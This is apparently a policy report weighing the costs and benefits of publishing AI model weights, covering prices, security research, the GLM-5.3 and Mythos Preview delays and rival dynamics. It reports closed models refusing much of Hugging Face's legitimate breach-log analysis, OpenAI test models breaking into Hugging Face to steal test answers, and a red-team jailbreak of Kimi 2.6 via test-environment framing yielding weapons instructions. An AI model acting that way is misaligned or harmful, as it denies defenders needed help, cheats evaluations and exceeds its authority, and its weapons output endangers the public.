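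Nagle and Yue also estimated what users of open models would have paid if those models had not existed and the users had switched to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Total spending would have risen by 1.0% to 3.5%, or $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. This estimate is closer to what a developer needs to know, but it covers all open models together, and one more release would account for only part of the savings. The increase is small because relatively few customers used open models and some closed models are also cheap.

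Customers have since moved towards open models. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew from 7.5 trillion tokens in January 2026 to 58 trillion in July, while the share going to closed models from the four leading American developers fell from 62% to 23%. Recalculating the savings would therefore probably give a larger figure. But OpenRouter attracts customers who like to switch. Fortune (2026) reports that Ramp, which tracks business spending, found that only 6.1% of the businesses buying AI in July paid for platforms that serve open models, up from 4.5% in January.

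How much money a single release saves users depends on which other models are available. Taboga reports that one standard set of tests cost $2,437 to run on Kimi K3, $3,443 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 on Claude Fable 5. The same tests cost $712 on GLM-5.2, which was already open, and $640 on Grok 4.5, which is closed. Kimi K3 saved money for people who needed nearly the best quality, but people who could accept slightly lower quality already had cheaper models.

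Publishing weights lowers prices mainly by letting other companies host the same model. Nagle and Yue counted 16 hosts for the open model DeepSeek-V3, but only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Five services offered Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that open models limit what closed developers can charge even if no customers switch, because they could. Nagle and Yue's reverse calculation leaves out this effect because they assume closed models would have cost the same without open competitors.

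Open models may put little pressure on prices at the top of the market. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that American prices per token kept rising in 2026, although Chinese open models were 60% to 90% cheaper. Minevich (2026) reports in *The AI 'death zone' is here* that Anthropic handled about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but received roughly half of the spending. Customers with the hardest work seem willing to pay higher prices, so only an open model that can do that work would put much pressure on those prices. This makes a frontier release worth more than another mid-range one.

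However, much of what customers save is money the developer loses. Suppose a closed model costs $1.60 per million tokens to run and sells for $2, and customers buy 100 million tokens a month. If the developer publishes the weights, competition between hosts lowers the price to $1.60. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1%, so customers might buy 125 million tokens. They save $40 a month on the tokens they were already buying, and the developer loses the same $40. The 25 million extra tokens are worth about $5 more to customers than they cost to produce. The monthly benefit is about $45 if only customers count, and about $5 if the developer's income counts too.

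### Private use and protection from being cut off

People who run models on their own machines to keep their data private mostly use small ones. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75% of downloads. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most people who run AI at home lose little when a model of that size is withheld.

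Organisations with their own data centres have more to gain, but they also need staff who can run and monitor the model. Taboga points out that banks, hospitals and public bodies often want a supplier that accepts legal responsibility for handling their data. A closed developer can offer that in a contract, which a downloaded model doesn't come with. The main beneficiaries are organisations that can't send data out, can run a very large model, and need one better than existing open models. If 500 such organisations each gained $200,000 a year, the total benefit would be $100 million a year.

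Having the weights also protects users if a developer or government cuts off access, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. An older open model already provides some of this protection. Suppose a company loses $10,000 a day with no model at all and $2,000 a day when it falls back on an older open one. In a two-week outage, having the newer weights would save it $28,000, rather than the $140,000 they would save if it had no older model. If such an outage has a 10% chance of happening in a year, the added protection from the newer weights is worth $2,800 a year to that company.

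### Safety research and independent checking

Researchers need the weights to trace how a model produces an answer internally, or to alter parts of it and see what changes. For many questions, they can use any reasonably capable open-weight model. Someone studying how training produces refusals, for example, can work on Qwen or gpt-oss. Releasing new weights helps this research most when a behaviour appears only in more capable models, or when the researcher is studying one particular model.

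Outsiders can do other checks without weights, as they did when they noticed that GPT-4o had begun to flatter its users. The security company Mindgard spent a week getting past the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot. CBS News reports that Mindgard interfered with the model's instructions and got it to respond as if it were in a test environment. The model then produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. Outside checking improves safety only if the developer responds, and Moonshot had not replied to Mindgard's alert when CBS published its report.

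A closed developer can give chosen outsiders deeper access. OpenAI (2026) said in July that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, would assess how its models had behaved in a security breach. One of the models was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a policy of publishing the weights of released models would not have let anyone examine it. But OpenAI decided whom to work with. With public weights, a critic whom the developer would never invite can study the model and publish the results without asking permission.

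The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that what such a critic can learn is still limited without the training data and code. A developer that publishes only the weights should therefore not count the full value of transparency as a benefit of the release.

The savings estimates don't include any of this research. Nagle and Yue left out the value of shared knowledge and of fine-tuning, which they thought might together exceed the savings they measured. A developer could at least ask researchers which studies they would do with the new weights that they can't do with existing open models or through supervised access.

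### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, an AI system broke into the servers of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to run its own code on a server, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The intruder left a log of more than 17,000 events.

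Hugging Face wanted to use AI agents to read the log and work out what the intruder had done. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026). The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so neither the attack data nor the credentials in the log left its systems. The analysis took hours, and Hugging Face says such work would usually take days.

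Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion. It had been testing the hacking ability of these closed models with their refusals reduced and without their normal safeguards, and they broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The safeguards on other closed models then hindered the defence.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it benefits from this story. But it also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to choose and check a self-hosted model before they need one.

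The open model already existed, which is the most important detail for a developer deciding whether to publish. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a month before the disclosure, according to Elcomsoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*. CAISI estimated that it was about four months behind the frontier at hacking, but it was good enough for this analysis. Publishing a stronger model would have helped only if that model had done the analysis faster or better. But if every developer had withheld its weights, Hugging Face would have had no open model to fall back on. The case is therefore strong evidence that defenders need at least one capable open model, and much weaker evidence that they need the weights of every frontier model.

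Vetted access might have provided much of the same benefit. OpenAI has a programme that gives vetted security teams wider use of its models, but it admitted Hugging Face only after the breach. If Hugging Face had joined earlier and the programme had lifted the relevant filters, a closed model could probably have analysed the log, possibly better than GLM-5.2 did.

Hugging Face would still have had to send the log, including the credentials, to an outside company. If that company had been OpenAI, the evidence would have gone to the developer whose models had carried out the attack. Emergency admission could help victims who have not enrolled in advance, but a service on the developer's servers can't be as private as a local copy. More broadly, Forrester says organisations increasingly depend on restrictions that someone else controls. Small companies may be the last to get vetted access, though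 many also lack the hardware to run GLM-5.2.

### Concentration of power

If a few companies control the most capable models, they can decide what everyone else pays, which requests to refuse and whom to cut off. They can also learn a great deal about their customers' work. A government that wants to censor or monitor people's use of AI can pressure a few companies much more easily than it can pressure thousands. On this argument, closed models are dangerous even if no outsider misuses them, because the companies or whoever controls them might misuse them.

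A developer that publishes its weights permanently gives up some of that power, because it no longer controls the copies. Independent developers, many of whom adapt and share other people's models, accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, according to Hugging Face (2026).

However, running the largest models still takes many chips. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing capacity. Taboga argues that customers buy a complete service, including software tools, search, servers and contractual guarantees, and that publishing weights provides none of these. Cloud companies have the chips, so releasing weights moves some power to them from the model's developer. Google, which is both a cloud company and a developer of closed models, would keep much of its power.

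A release may even hurt small developers most. Between 15 and 17 July, around the launch of Kimi K3, shares in Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) fell by 35.1% and shares in MiniMax by 17.1%, while Alibaba's fell by 0.7% and Tencent's by 1.3%. Taboga suggests that investors expected the new competitor to hurt companies that mainly sell models, while larger firms could rely on other businesses. If they were right, strong free models could leave fewer independent developers. But company earnings, a wider fall in chip shares and news of war between the United States and Iran came on the same days, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the release.

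Use of open models is also concentrated. The Open Source Initiative reports that about 200 models, 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads. This concentration gives the makers of the popular models influence, but less control than a closed developer has.

The advantage specific to closed companies is their lead over open models, which for hacking is about four to seven months of progress. Releasing the weights of one frontier model would erase that lead over anyone with enough chips, until a closed developer produced something better. The developer that released the weights could still withhold its next model. A developer that wants to reduce concentration would therefore have to keep releasing weights, and a single release has much less benefit than a lasting policy.

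### Building on a rival's model

People who can't get one developer's weights may build their products on another's. This loss can outlast the replacement lag, so it belongs in E, the term for lasting effects. In 2026 Chinese developers have benefited most, especially Alibaba with its Qwen models.

Lambert and Brand count how often the main open language models are downloaded and how many derivatives, or adapted versions, other people build from them. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) and Constellation Research give later figures from Hugging Face.

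| Measure | Chinese models | American models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads, November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | Lambert and Brand |
| Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | 70% | About 26% | Lambert and Brand |
| Downloads in 2026, to August | Qwen: 2.05 billion | Google: 418 million; Meta: 227 million | CCPIT |
| Total derivatives, August 2026 | Qwen: 151,448 | Google: 82,506; Meta: about 58,000 | Constellation Research |
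| Share of OpenRouter traffic, open and closed, July 2026 | Over 60% | About 30% | Minevich |

Download counts are a rough measure of use. Automated tests download small models repeatedly, while a large company may download a model once and run it for thousands of people. Reports also differ on the period a total covers. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, says that Qwen reached 3 billion downloads in six months. CCPIT, a Chinese trade body, describes the same 3 billion as the all-time total, which fits better with the 1 billion that Qwen had reached by January.

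Rai explains that an early lead might last because developers adapt and build on a popular model, and their work attracts more users. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models and China's manufacturing strength reinforce each other, because cheap AI spreads through factories, logistics and robotics. Minevich adds that countries can export their standards along with their models. A model's maker also chooses how the model answers politically sensitive questions and could hide flaws in it.

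The security risk depends partly on where the model runs. Taboga notes that a Chinese company's online service may have to give data to the Chinese authorities. Running the same company's weights on an American server need not send the company any data, though any dangers hidden in the weights would remain. An American business that switches from Claude to a local copy of Qwen may therefore give China some influence but no data.

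The history of open models suggests that such influence can fade quickly. European models were the basis for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 4% two years later. Meta's Llama models handled 37.4% of open-model traffic on OpenRouter in January 2025, but by August none was among the monthly top ten models that Lambert and Brand used to calculate the shares. An open model released by the Chinese company Xiaomi in December 2025 had a 27.2% share by January. Demirer and colleagues also found frequent turnover among the leading models.

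Some users do stay with a model family, as Llama and Google's Gemma models each still accounted for about 10% of new derivatives long after Qwen had overtaken them. A developer can allow for this by estimating how quickly users who leave for a rival come back. If withholding its weights sends 1,000 companies to a rival, and a fifth of those remaining return every three months, about 410 are still with the rival after one year and 170 after two.

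A developer may also be able to win users without publishing its best model. OpenAI kept its stronger models closed, but six months after release, its gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth most popular model of similar size had at the same age. Since small models account for most downloads, a company that regularly publishes good small ones could win much of this influence at far less risk. It would still lose users who need the best open model for difficult work.

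### Revenue for further research

Developers fund new models partly with income from existing ones, or with investment that depends on future earnings. A company that publishes its best model's weights loses some of that income to other hosts. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) used Hugging Face data to estimate what model owners gain and lose by being open. It found that the short-term benefits covered less than half of the costs, so companies that publish weights must be counting on longer-term gains. A developer that can't wait for those gains may have to cut its research or stop publishing weights.

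Open models have not yet deprived the industry of customers or computing power. Taboga estimates that weekly use of the four leading American developers' closed models on OpenRouter grew nearly fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, even as their share of traffic fell. After DeepSeek released its cheap open model R1 in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, partly because investors expected developers to need fewer chips. Yet Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. Cheap models appear to have increased AI use enough to keep demand for chips growing.

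Greater use does not necessarily mean greater profit, and closed developers might have earned even more without open competitors. These figures also come from a period when the leading American companies kept their best models closed. They show that those companies could grow alongside slightly weaker open models, but provide little evidence about what would happen to a company that released the weights of its own best model.

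A developer that counts lost research funding should avoid counting the same money twice. In the earlier example, the total benefit of $5 already accounts for the $40 the developer loses. If the developer would have spent $10 of that on research, the additional loss is only the research's value to the public above its $10 cost. The developer should subtract from this loss the corresponding gain from any research that customers do with the $40 they save.

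## Deciding whether to delay a release, and for how long

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher wrote a paper about building on wild land that nobody could later restore. They showed that a government that expects to learn more about the land's value should be slower to build than the average of the possible outcomes suggests, even if it doesn't mind taking risks. Waiting lets it use what it learns before making a permanent change. Economists call this extra value of waiting quasi-option value. The argument also applies to model weights, which a developer can publish later but can never take back.

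### A two-period example

Suppose a developer divides the coming year in half. It thinks there is a 70% chance that public weights would do 10 units of net good per half-year compared with API access, and a 30% chance that they would do 20 units of net harm. On average, publishing gains 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 unit per half-year.

| Plan | First half | Second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 1 | 1 | 2 |
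| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then publish | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait, learn whether the model is dangerous, then decide | 0 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 7 |

If a developer can find out by midyear whether the model is dangerous, waiting is worth 5 units more than publishing now. The developer gives up 1 unit in the first half of the year and gains 6 in the second by avoiding a 30% chance of losing 20. A developer that considered only the first two plans would publish now instead of waiting.

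If the developer could recall the weights, it would do even better by publishing at once and withdrawing them if they proved dangerous, for a total of 1 + 7 = 8. Waiting is better than publishing only because a recall is impossible. The example also assumes that the developer can learn as much by waiting as by publishing. It can learn a lot from API customers and from modifying its own copies, but it may not think of everything that other people would do with the weights.

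### When another month is worth it

Tests are rarely conclusive. If they detect only half of dangerous models, waiting is worth 7 − 0.15 × 20 = 4 units, still more than the 2 from publishing now. Waiting is worth less than publishing now if the tests detect fewer than one dangerous model in six.

A rival's release can also make what the developer learns useless. If a rival is certain to publish an equivalent model at midyear, the second half of the year will turn out the same whatever the developer has learned, and waiting only loses the 1 unit from the first half. If the rival publishes with probability r, waiting gains 6 × (1 − r) and loses 1, so it is worthwhile as long as r is below about 83%. If the tests also recognise only half of dangerous models, a 70% chance of a rival's release reduces the gain to 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, slightly less than the 1 unit lost.

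The other reason to wait is to give people time to improve their defences. Repairs last, so this gain survives a rival's release.

Together these considerations give a stopping rule. The developer should wait another month if:

(1 − r) × K + D > b − h

Here K is the value of what the developer expects to learn during the month, r is the chance that a rival publishes an equivalent model by the end of the month, and D is the lasting reduction in harm from defensive work that people do before attackers get the weights. The right-hand side is the net benefit the public forgoes that month. If h is larger than b, this net benefit is negative, and withholding is worthwhile even if nobody learns or repairs anything. The harder case is a model that looks beneficial on average but might be dangerous.

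Applying the rule one month at a time can end a delay too early, because some information arrives all at once. Suppose a study will take three months, its result is worth 6 units, and the public forgoes 1 unit for each month of delay. In the first month K is zero, so the rule favours publishing. But if a rival has a 15% chance of publishing each month, the whole delay gains 0.85³ × 6 = 3.7 units on average, while the public forgoes 2.6. If the monthly chance is 30%, the gain is 2.1 and the loss is 2.2. The developer should therefore also compare the total gains and losses up to each date when it expects a result.

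### GPT-2 and waiting for information

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest version because it feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the largest in November, so before each release it could see how people had used the previous one.

Outside partners studied the larger versions in the meantime. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's news articles were, and the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest. Releasing the largest version therefore added little to the danger OpenAI had worried about most. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest version's text, and by November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

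The two Brown University graduates had published their copy of the largest version in August. After that, OpenAI could still learn about the model, but withholding it no longer kept an equivalent from the public, so the last three months of the delay achieved little. The earlier months gave OpenAI useful evidence and did little harm, since few people needed the largest version urgently. But GPT-2 was a weak model by later standards, and nobody knows whether the same procedure would have revealed the danger of a more harmful one in time.

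### Project Glasswing and the defender head start

Anthropic delayed Claude Mythos Preview mainly so that others could improve their defences. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company worried most about the model's ability to turn separate flaws into a complete attack. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. The defender head start is the time between these organisations getting access and attackers getting access to a similar model without safeguards.

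Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity within about a month. It gives no total for how many they fixed, but it reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. That was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier.

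Anthropic publishes better figures for a separate effort, in which it itself searches open-source software for flaws and reports them to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the count for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the one for 2 November. These totals cover flaws of every severity and include some that other Claude models found.

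| Open-source vulnerabilities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates, in late August, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview's exploit results. If maintainers issued patches at a steady rate, they had patched about 400 of the open-source flaws by then. Defenders had also fixed hundreds of known flaws in Firefox. The partners may have fixed thousands, but the published figures don't establish that.

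In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. The security company VulnCheck noticed that Anthropic's dashboard listed only 27 fixed flaws when Anthropic had announced 88 advisories. This is partly because Anthropic names a flaw only after its disclosure period ends, so that attackers can't use the list. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding beforehand so that outsiders can later check that it didn't change the record. This is reasonable, but it means outsiders can properly judge a head start only after it is over.

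Anthropic overestimated how long other companies would take to release models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's. It had expected this to take 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Within a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so OpenAI could still monitor its users. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) still estimated that it would be 6 to 12 months before many companies had such models and could release them without adequate safeguards. GLM-5.3 was released less than three months later.

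A careful forecast based on past trends would also have been misleading. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. Adding the usual four-to-seven-month gap between open and closed models gives a head start of 11 to 14 months. The head start lasted less than five months by Anthropic's tests, though by Epoch AI's index no open-weight model had caught up by August. A developer that relies on a head start should plan to finish the most valuable repairs in the first few weeks.

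The delay also disadvantaged defenders outside the programme. A small company, for example, could not use Mythos Preview to check its own code. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, including suppliers of power, water and health care, but wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. Under the stopping rule, restricted access raises D for the partners and lowers it for everyone else.

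Anthropic tried to reduce this downside by giving people the model's results without access to the model itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service in which the newer Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't instruct it to write an attack. The service opened to business customers on 21 August, only about a week before GLM-5.3's weights came out. A developer that can build such a service should have it ready when the delay starts.

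### Whether finding flaws faster than fixing them helps attackers

Some critics doubt that searching for flaws helps defenders if nobody can repair them fast enough. In April, Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that known but unrepaired flaws would accumulate and that attackers would benefit in the near term, since they need only one flaw to get in.

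The first half of that prediction came true. Between May and November, the number of reported open-source flaws with no known patch tripled. Maintainers issued about 100 patches a month, and at that rate they would need nearly four years to deal with the remaining 4,458 reports even if no more arrived. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

These figures probably overstate the backlog. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some reports were only days old in November. More than 3,000 of the reports also went to maintainers without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. On the other hand, Anthropic wrote in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, a figure that presumably excludes unpatched flaws. At the time, 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported had a patch.

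A growing list of known flaws does not by itself help attackers, because the flaws were already in the software and an attacker with a similar model could find many of them independently. Searching for flaws helps attackers if the list leaks, if repairs draw attention to the flaws, or if so many reports arrive that they distract maintainers from more urgent work.

An example shows how likely a leak must be to outweigh the repairs. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers with a new open-weight model would find half of them. Defenders search first, find 80 and fix 10. Attackers then find half of the remaining 90, or 45, instead of 50. If the defenders' list leaks, attackers learn of the 70 unrepaired flaws on it and find half of the 20 that defenders missed, for a total of 80. The search therefore leaves attackers with fewer usable flaws on average if the chance of a leak is below one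 in seven. If defenders fix 40 of the 80, attackers have 50 usable flaws even after a leak, the same number as if defenders had never searched.

The risk of a leak is real, since members of an online forum gained access to Mythos Preview in April. Repairs can also reveal flaws to anyone who compares the old code with the new, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a flaw as patched once a fix has landed in the project's code, but users may install the fix much later. Attackers could therefore still exploit some of the 629 patched flaws.

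Patching speed depends heavily on who does the work. In three weeks, companies used the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in code they owned. Volunteer open-source maintainers took more than five months to fix about a quarter as many flaws that Anthropic had reported. The comparison is rough because the flaws may differ in difficulty, but it suggests that many volunteers needed time more than better tools for finding bugs. In August Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for organisations securing open-source software. The credits pay for the use of Claude, which can draft and check patches, but not for volunteers' time. Paying maintainers during a delay might increase D more than sending them another thousand reports.

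### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights about two weeks later. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, explains that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected during training. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

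Z.ai withheld less than Anthropic had. Customers could pay to use GLM-5.3 on Z.ai's servers while the weights were still private, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But Z.ai reserved the model's most sensitive hacking functions for verified users.

Reports disagree about when the delay ended, so it lasted either 11 or 14 days. *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology firm noze, dates the release of the weights to 25 August, three days early. *GLM-5.3* (2026), by the German site KIberblick, gives 28 August. Both could be right if Z.ai uploaded the files on 25 August and made them public on 28 August.

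Baptista and Chen list the safeguards that Z.ai described: systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights, so downloaded copies lack the screening and monitoring.

The model card has a long table of test scores but no results from Z.ai's safety review with selected partners, so outsiders can't tell what the partners tested or whether anything they found could have stopped the release. KIberblick also concludes that nobody outside the company can judge what the two weeks achieved.

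Two weeks of work may have improved GLM-5.3's refusals, but they were still weak in later tests. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The Straits Times reported that GLM-5.3 also refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's tests.

The delay was also too short for most repairs. Z.ai reported finding 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the company had publicly disclosed 53 of these at launch and kept the rest secret while it notified the projects. Some of the secret ones may already have had fixes. But maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public, so those who first heard from Z.ai at launch had less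 than a sixth of the usual time before the weights came out.

Z.ai published two models under different licences, which caused some confusion. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that allows almost any use. The full GLM-5.3 has its own licence, with nearly identical wording and one added condition. If a company sells access to run or fine-tune models, and its group has revenue above $10 billion over twelve months, it must pass a security review before using the model commercially. Z.ai conducts the review and decides what it involves.

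That condition might lead the largest cloud companies to add safeguards, but it doesn't affect a criminal group that runs its own copy. It also gives Z.ai some power over its biggest potential competitors, so safety may not be the condition's only purpose.

### How the three delays ended

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the developer hold back? | Weights of the larger versions | Weights and public use | Weights |
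| From whom? | Everyone except research partners | Everyone except about 50 organisations, later about 200 | Everyone except selected partners; customers could use the model on Z.ai's servers |
| For how long? | About nine months for the largest version | Weights still private; head start of under five months by Anthropic's tests | 11 or 14 days |
| What did people do meanwhile? | Studied misuse and built a detector | Searched for flaws and fixed some | Tested the model and added safeguards |
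| What ended the delay? | OpenAI saw little misuse, and others had already published a copy | GLM-5.3 ended much of the head start | Z.ai reached its announced date |

Z.ai announced a date, which helped users plan and made the promise hard to abandon. But a fixed date ends the delay whether or not the work is finished. Anthropic instead made wider access depend on developing much stronger safeguards. A condition like this fits the purpose of a delay better, but the company can keep deciding that its safeguards aren't strong enough.

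A developer can combine the two by publishing a list of the tests and repairs it is waiting for, and a date on which it will either release the weights or explain what is still missing. It should also decide in advance what it will do if a rival releases its weights first. For a defensive delay, the developer should track progress on the list by counting the repairs installed in important software, because the number of flaws found or weeks elapsed doesn't measure protection.

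### Why biology is different

In cybersecurity, defenders can use the withheld model to find a flaw and draft the repair, which the software's maker can then copy to millions of machines. A model that could help someone create a dangerous virus offers no such direct route to protection, because defenders would not know which virus to prepare for and every vaccinated person needs a physical dose.

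The COVID-19 vaccines show how long this takes even at record speed. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccines that December. Producing and distributing enough doses for most of the world took much longer. Vaccine developers working before an attack might have no sequence to start from.

Defensive work that takes longer is much less likely to finish before a rival publishes its model's weights. If the chance of a rival's release is 5% each month, a three-month programme of software repairs has an 86% chance of finishing first, while a three-year programme to develop and stockpile treatments has a 16% chance. Some biological defences take less time, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA or buying protective masks. But a delay helps only if someone pays for these defences before it ends,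 and one AI company can't require every DNA supplier to check its customers.

Information also arrives slowly. The trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with and without AI took eight weeks and was too small to rule out a meaningful effect. A few months of API access without an attack would provide little reassurance, because attacks are rare and planning one could take longer than the delay.

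For a model that adds substantially to the danger from biological weapons, K and D are therefore likely to be small in any one month, and the decision depends mainly on whether h exceeds b. If it does, each additional month of delay is worthwhile, even though no vaccine will be ready by the end of it. If it doesn't, a delay of a few months mostly postpones the benefits. A developer that wants to publish sooner could train a version without the dangerous biological material and release that instead, provided that it tests how easily someone could teach the model the omitted material.

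## Allowing for how rivals respond, and for rules that bind them

Developers who favour publishing weights often argue that withholding them is pointless because someone else will release an equivalent model anyway. The argument has four premises: a rival can build such a model, the rival will publish its weights, it will do so soon, and the first developer's choice does not affect what the rival does.

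### Testing the claim premise by premise

Rivals can catch up, at least in hacking. OpenAI nearly matched Mythos Preview within a month, and according to Anthropic's tests, Z.ai did so in under five months. But OpenAI kept its model closed, so a company that can publish an equivalent won't necessarily do it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that Chinese developers published their models because they were close behind the leaders and were willing to give up revenue for trust, worldwide adoption and a recognised brand. This becomes less attractive once a company's models are good enough to sell, and Alibaba already keeps its best ones closed.

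The rival also has to publish soon. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a particular rival can match the model within a year, a 70% chance that it would then publish the weights, and a 60% chance that it would do so within six months if it published at all. Although each of these is more likely than not, multiplying them gives only a 38% chance of a release within six months.

If two such rivals act independently, the chance that at least one publishes within six months rises to 61%. But Z.ai and Moonshot both answer to the Chinese government, which could stop both from publishing with a single decision.

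The premise that the developer's choice has no influence on its rivals is harder to defend. Published weights give rivals something to study and build on, so publication may bring forward the next dangerous model as well as this one. If that model arrives two months earlier and does 4 units of net harm a month, publishing causes another 8 units of harm. But withholding can also encourage a rival to publish, because the first company to release a strong open-weight model gets most of the attention. A developer should therefore ask how each likely rival would respond to each option.

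### When each developer expects the other to publish

Suppose developers A and B have equally dangerous models and must decide at the same time whether to publish. The scores below are invented and measure how well each outcome serves each developer's own goals, which include profit and avoiding a disaster. A's score comes first.

| | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
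| A publishes | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If two rival companies both withhold their model weights, both sell API access and the public is safer. If only one publishes its weights, it gains users but helps cause harm. Its rival suffers from that harm and loses customers.

If A is sure what B will do, A does better by doing the same. Withholding gives A 4 rather than 3 if B withholds, and publishing gives A 2 rather than 0 if B publishes. If A thinks B will publish with probability p, withholding is worth 4 × (1 − p) on average and publishing is worth 3 × (1 − p) + 2 × p, so publishing is better when p is above one third.

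B reasons the same way. If each thinks there is a 40% chance the other will publish, both publish and get 2 instead of 4. Each can then truthfully say that the other released its model anyway, although neither would have published if it had trusted the other to hold back.

In this situation, A only needs to convince B that it will withhold, because B then has no reason to publish. But if publishing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each company would do better by publishing, regardless of what the other did, and promises would not help. A penalty of more than 2 units for publishing would make withholding the better choice in every case.

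Real developers probably differ in how they respond to rivals. A company with many API customers loses revenue by publishing its weights, so it may be willing to withhold them if its rivals do the same. A challenger with few customers may gain from publishing whatever anyone else does. A promise by Anthropic to keep its weights private might therefore reassure OpenAI without changing what Z.ai does.

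### The unilateralist's curse

A harmful release can also happen when every developer ignores its rivals and cares only about the public. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement, the action happens if even one of them thinks it is a good idea.

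Suppose publishing a certain model would do 10 units of net harm. Five developers have equivalent models and estimate the net benefit of publication at −25, −18, −11, −4 and +8. Their average estimate, −10, is correct, and four of them would withhold. But the fifth publishes, so the outcome for everyone depends on the most optimistic estimate.

The problem gets worse as the number of developers grows. If each has a 20% chance of mistaking a harmful model for a beneficial one, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 20% with one developer, 67% with five and 89% with ten.

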